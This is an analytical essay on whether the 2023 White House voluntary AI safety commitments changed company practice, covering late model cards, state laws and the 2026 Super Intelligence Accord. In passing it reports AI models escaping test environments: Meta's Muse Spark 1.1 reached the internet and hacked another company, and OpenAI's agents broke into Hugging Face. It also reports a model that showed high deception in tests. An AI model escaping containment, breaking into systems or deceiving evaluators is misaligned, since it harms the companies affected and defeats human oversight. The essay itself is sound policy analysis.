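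Harris told the Senate that the White House commitments were positive steps but "not enough". He said that voluntary self-regulation fails because a less responsible competitor takes the business of a responsible one. His example was Facebook, which in 2018 reduced the number of viral videos that users saw and left an opening for TikTok. He also warned that company lobbyists weaken bills at the last minute by changing "shalls" to "mays", even though the companies' chief executives publicly ask for regulation.

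The Facebook example is less damaging to the White House pledges than it looks, because Facebook acted alone, while a joint promise is meant to get competitors to accept the same burden together. Harris's objection would apply if an important competitor stayed out, or if signatories could ignore the promise without anyone noticing. Both were true here, since xAI never signed and nobody monitored the companies that did.

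There is little evidence either way on whether the pledges delayed regulation. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law before the pledges and passed none in the year after, so the pledges aren't needed to explain its inaction. The executive order came three months after the first signing and made some of the promised conduct compulsory, and the European Union carried on with its AI Act. Some members of Congress may have felt less urgency because companies had promised to behave, but nobody has shown this. There is better support for the complaint that the pledges created an illusion of action.

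### What would a pledge need in order to show an effect?

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, all of them responses to problems they ran into while scoring this one.

The researchers want each commitment to state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. Ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement between the two who scored the companies. The promise to protect children was especially ambiguous. Meta received credit for working with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the goal was so vague, the researchers could give credit for a helpful step but could not judge whether the company was doing well overall.

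They also want commitments targeted at particular companies or roles in the industry. Targeting could spare companies pointless promises and also make commitments deeper. The White House could have asked each signatory for something it was not yet doing, such as a self-replication test at Meta or an AI bounty at IBM.

Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend public verification, for example through a report six months after signing. They note that some of these ideas appear in a 2024 set of White House commitments on sexual images made without consent.

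Such a report would show change only if each company had also recorded its baseline on the day it signed. Resources calls a realistic, agreed baseline a critical step, and the 33/50 program shows the problem with setting the starting date too early.

Combined, these ideas would turn the White House's red-teaming pledge into something like this invented example. On signing, each company would publish a page about its newest model, reporting whether it tested the model for each danger on the list, who did the testing, how long it took and whether outsiders were involved. Six months later, the company would fill in the same page for its newest model at that time. Any reader could compare the two pages and see what had changed.

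Even that would not prove that the pledge caused the change. We would also need the same information about companies that didn't sign. Simmons and von Stein could argue in such detail because the IMF publishes data on countries' policies whether or not they have accepted Article VIII, and the economists who studied 33/50 had a national inventory that factories had to report to. A government could ask AI companies that didn't sign to fill in the same page.

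Companies might not agree to any of this, because a precise promise is easier to break and the baseline page could embarrass a company that had done no testing. Downs and colleagues would expect fewer companies to sign a deeper pledge, or those that signed to keep it less often, unless somebody was prepared to enforce it. But the White House could have asked for the baseline page without asking anyone to do more testing. Writing it would have taken a company that was already red-teaming its models a day or two, and the public would have learned something useful if a company refused.

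## Did the practices last after the politics changed?

Joe Biden left office in January 2025, 18 months after the first companies signed. Donald Trump had no interest in holding companies to promises they had made to Biden, so his return further tested the pledges. If a company dropped a practice once the White House stopped asking for it, its promise had not been sustaining that practice. A practice could have survived because the company wanted it anyway or because the pledge had made it a habit, and we can't tell which from its survival alone.

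The test is rough because other things changed too. Models became much more capable, competition increased, and California passed a law that covers some of the same practices. A company may have kept a practice because of the law, or dropped it because a rival was about to launch something better.

### The pledges without their sponsor

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, ending the legal duty to report red-teaming results to the government. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, says he "eliminated" Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". But the commitments were promises by companies, so he could not revoke them. His administration neither renewed them nor told companies to withdraw them.

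The change of administration gave companies that wanted to drop their safety work a good opportunity. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Even so, several technology companies confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed. OpenAI was still citing the pledges in June 2026, when it wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that frontier developers had "already adopted White House voluntary commitments" and counted these among the building blocks of a national safety framework.

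Anthropic briefly seemed to have dropped its pledges. In November 2024, Anthropic (2024) listed them among its voluntary commitments on its Transparency Hub, the web page that Wang and colleagues had praised. In early March 2025, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that they were gone. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the company appeared to have given no notice, and had left up its Biden-era promises on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

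Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the group that the removal wasn't "a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the commitments (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). By 28 August 2025, Anthropic had put the pledges back in their old place, fourth of eight (Anthropic, 2025).

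The restoration supports Clark's account, and Anthropic was still describing outside red-teaming, bounties and model reports that August. The November 2024 page may be better evidence than the removal. Anthropic named the related commitments under most of the practices on that page, and it tied red-teaming, information sharing and model reports to the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. The 2023 pledges appear only in the closing list. The G7 code has a counterpart for all eight 2023 pledges, so Anthropic had probably started working from the newer texts before Biden left.

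### Late and missing safety reports

The two companies with the longest records of reporting on their models both slipped in the first months of 2025.

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, on 2 February. It published the system card on 25 February, when it opened the tool to more subscribers. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had tested the tool rigorously before the launch. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a model card. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card came out in mid-April, and outside experts complained that it was sparse and did not mention Google's safety framework. On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one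 because it was "not a frontier model".

Whether these releases broke the pledge depends on how we read "current industry frontier" in the scope clause:

| Release | Safety report | Covered if the frontier stays at July 2023? | Covered if the frontier moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | About three weeks late | Yes | Probably, since it ran on a version of o3, OpenAI's strongest model at the time |
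| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks late, and thin | Yes | Yes, it led a popular public ranking of models at launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | None | Yes, it was stronger than GPT-4 | No, OpenAI already had stronger models |

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the reading in which the frontier moves, although the company did not cite the clause. Google's explanation fits neither reading, because the text makes no exception for experimental releases and the public could already use the model. But the text also sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the promise even though the card was three weeks late.

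The better comparison is with what the companies did before they signed. OpenAI published its long report on GPT-4 the day it released the model, four months before the pledge. By 2025 it was releasing some products with a late report or none. Simmons argued that commitments can make a practice harder to abandon. If the pledge had done that, it should have helped keep OpenAI publishing its reports on time.

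But the change of government is a poor explanation for the slippage, because OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o and left gaps in its report on o1 while Biden was president. Companies faced competitive pressure under both administrations. OpenAI also still published some reports, including a system card for GPT-5 on the day the model launched that August.

xAI, which never signed, did worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, so people in the industry clearly saw prompt reporting as normal, whoever had signed what. But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and critics were turning to that text as well. When 60 British politicians wrote to Google in August 2025 about its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, they accused it of breaking its Seoul promises.

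The haste continued into 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the New York Times saw company emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, and that the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff had raised concerns months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The red-teaming pledge did not cover how securely a company should run its tests.

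### Practices that survived or grew

Outside testing has held up best. Anthropic named Britain's AI institute, its American counterpart and METR as outside evaluators in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking ability in July 2026, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies still work with the American institute, although it has been renamed and has become what Sanger (2026) calls "a bit player".

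By 2026, Meta also had an outside firm, Irregular, testing a model's hacking ability. The evidence is an incident in which Irregular set up the test incorrectly, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. Meta had used outside testers since before it signed the commitments, so the incident is evidence that an existing practice lasted, not that the pledge started it.

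Other practices grew under Trump. Amazon ran its study with nearly 800 participants, Microsoft started funding outside researchers, and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains whether it should keep developing and deploying its systems given their risks. It shares these reports with its board, and independent outsiders may review them. The company also reported that the Frontier Model Forum planned to extend its information sharing beyond its members.

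But some of Anthropic's promises became narrower. In 2024 it wrote that it published a model card "with each new model release", and by 2025 this had become "each new model family release". This may only have tidied up the wording, because elsewhere on the 2024 page Anthropic already limited the cards to new families. In 2024 it ran a private bounty for "model safety issues", while the programme it described in 2026 was for flaws in its classifier systems, which filter what goes into and comes out of the model. The later programme could exclude unsafe behaviour that has nothing to do with the filters.

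Anthropic also weakened a promise of its own in early 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that the company removed its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a robust commitment of this kind. Anthropic did not break the White House pledges, which never covered the decision to release a model. But the episode suggests that a company will rewrite a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep. The 2023 pledges have survived without revision partly because they required so little of companies.

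None of the companies cited the pledges to explain why some practices grew. OpenAI cited new kinds of misuse, and Anthropic increasingly cites the law.

### When the states stepped in

Three state laws now require some of what the companies promised:

- **California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act**, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.
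- **California's AI Transparency Act**, which legislators scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and sound and to offer a free detection tool.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves as its compliance document for the first California law. The framework covers Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities, its protection of model weights and its response to safety incidents. It sits alongside the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. On watermarking, Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was following technical developments, and in 2026 that it was preparing to comply with the law by the deadline.

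These laws make it unclear whether the pledges still apply. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. The text does not specify whether state regulations count, or what happens when a law covers only some of the eight subjects. If each pledge can expire separately, the one on public reports may have lapsed for companies under California's law. If all eight can only expire together, they still apply, because none of the three laws requires companies to pay for reports of flaws or to work on climate change.

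A leading lab that publishes a safety report after January 2026 may simply be obeying California law, so the report is not clear evidence that the pledges had an effect. The year 2025 was the only one in which the reporting pledge had neither a sympathetic president nor a state law behind it, and OpenAI and Google fell behind on reporting that year.

In December 2025 Trump tried to limit such state laws with an order against what the White House called an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." The order told the Federal Communications Commission to begin work on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted presidential executive order on a national artificial intelligence policy framework*. A binding federal standard would be the clearest trigger for the expiry clause, at least for the pledge on reports.

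### A second set of White House promises

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was also asking companies for voluntary promises. In August, officials agreed a framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others under which companies can give the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan's sources said the framework covers only closed models and that officials had not clearly defined which of those count. The administration did not publish the framework, whereas anyone could read the 2023 pledges and complain that a company had broken them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it.

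Trump published the next agreement himself. On 29 September 2026, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

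1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the safeguards work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

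The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They face no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with problems caused by bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to punish a broken public promise. The accord leaves room for later laws, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN.

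Five of the six companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI had not. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, though all three companies had signed in 2023. Two of the six leading labs are therefore outside the new agreement.

The two sets of promises cover different things:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
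| Signatories | 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Outsiders' role | Experts attack the models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board's role | None | A committee receives the auditors' reports |
| Reports to the public | For significant new models in scope | Not among the four steps |
| Watermarks and bounties | Yes | Not among the four steps |
| Penalty | None | None |

Sanger wrote that the accord closely echoed Biden's agreement, since both times companies agreed to monitor themselves because federal rules could not keep up. He asked whether an approach that seemed plausible in 2023 was enough in 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that the Biden administration had known that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", so it had followed them with an executive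 order. Buchanan thought the case for government action was now even clearer. He has consulted for Anthropic and was about to publish a book on efforts to control AI, but officials had already said much the same in July 2023.

Sanger thought the accord went further in one respect, with a promise to embed outside experts in the development process, where they could raise the alarm. Dario Amodei had proposed this in an essay a few weeks earlier. The four steps don't include that promise, and an auditor could assess a company's controls without working inside the company.

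The Associated Press observed that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. Sanger made a similar point about the executives who came to the lunch. Anthropic's page from July 2026 shows that, two months before the accord, the company was already sending its Risk Reports to its board and subjecting them to outside review, which covers much of the third and fourth steps. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. For these two companies, the accord seems largely to write down what they already did. Nvidia and xAI may have more to change, but the White House repeated its worst omission of 2023 by not requiring either company to publish its existing practices.

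Companies had also stopped some work without being told to. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had shown high levels of deception in tests. The accord would not have required this, and the 2023 pledges didn't cover it.

### Dates that outsiders can check

Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's account of what the companies agreed to do:

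- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

The 2023 commitments set no such deadlines. A company that had promised to use independent experts could say it was working on it, and Adobe took nearly eight months to extend its bounty without missing any deadline. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor and who it is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The same goes for the board meeting a month later, although the words "aim to" give the companies an excuse if it slips.

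The dates make it possible to check whether these measures exist, but not whether they are any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company picks and presumably pays its own auditor, as it picked its own red-teamers under the 2023 pledges. The companies also set the minimum standards themselves, and the White House's account includes no requirement to publish those standards or the auditor's findings. A company could meet every date by choosing a lenient auditor and setting a few standards it already satisfied.
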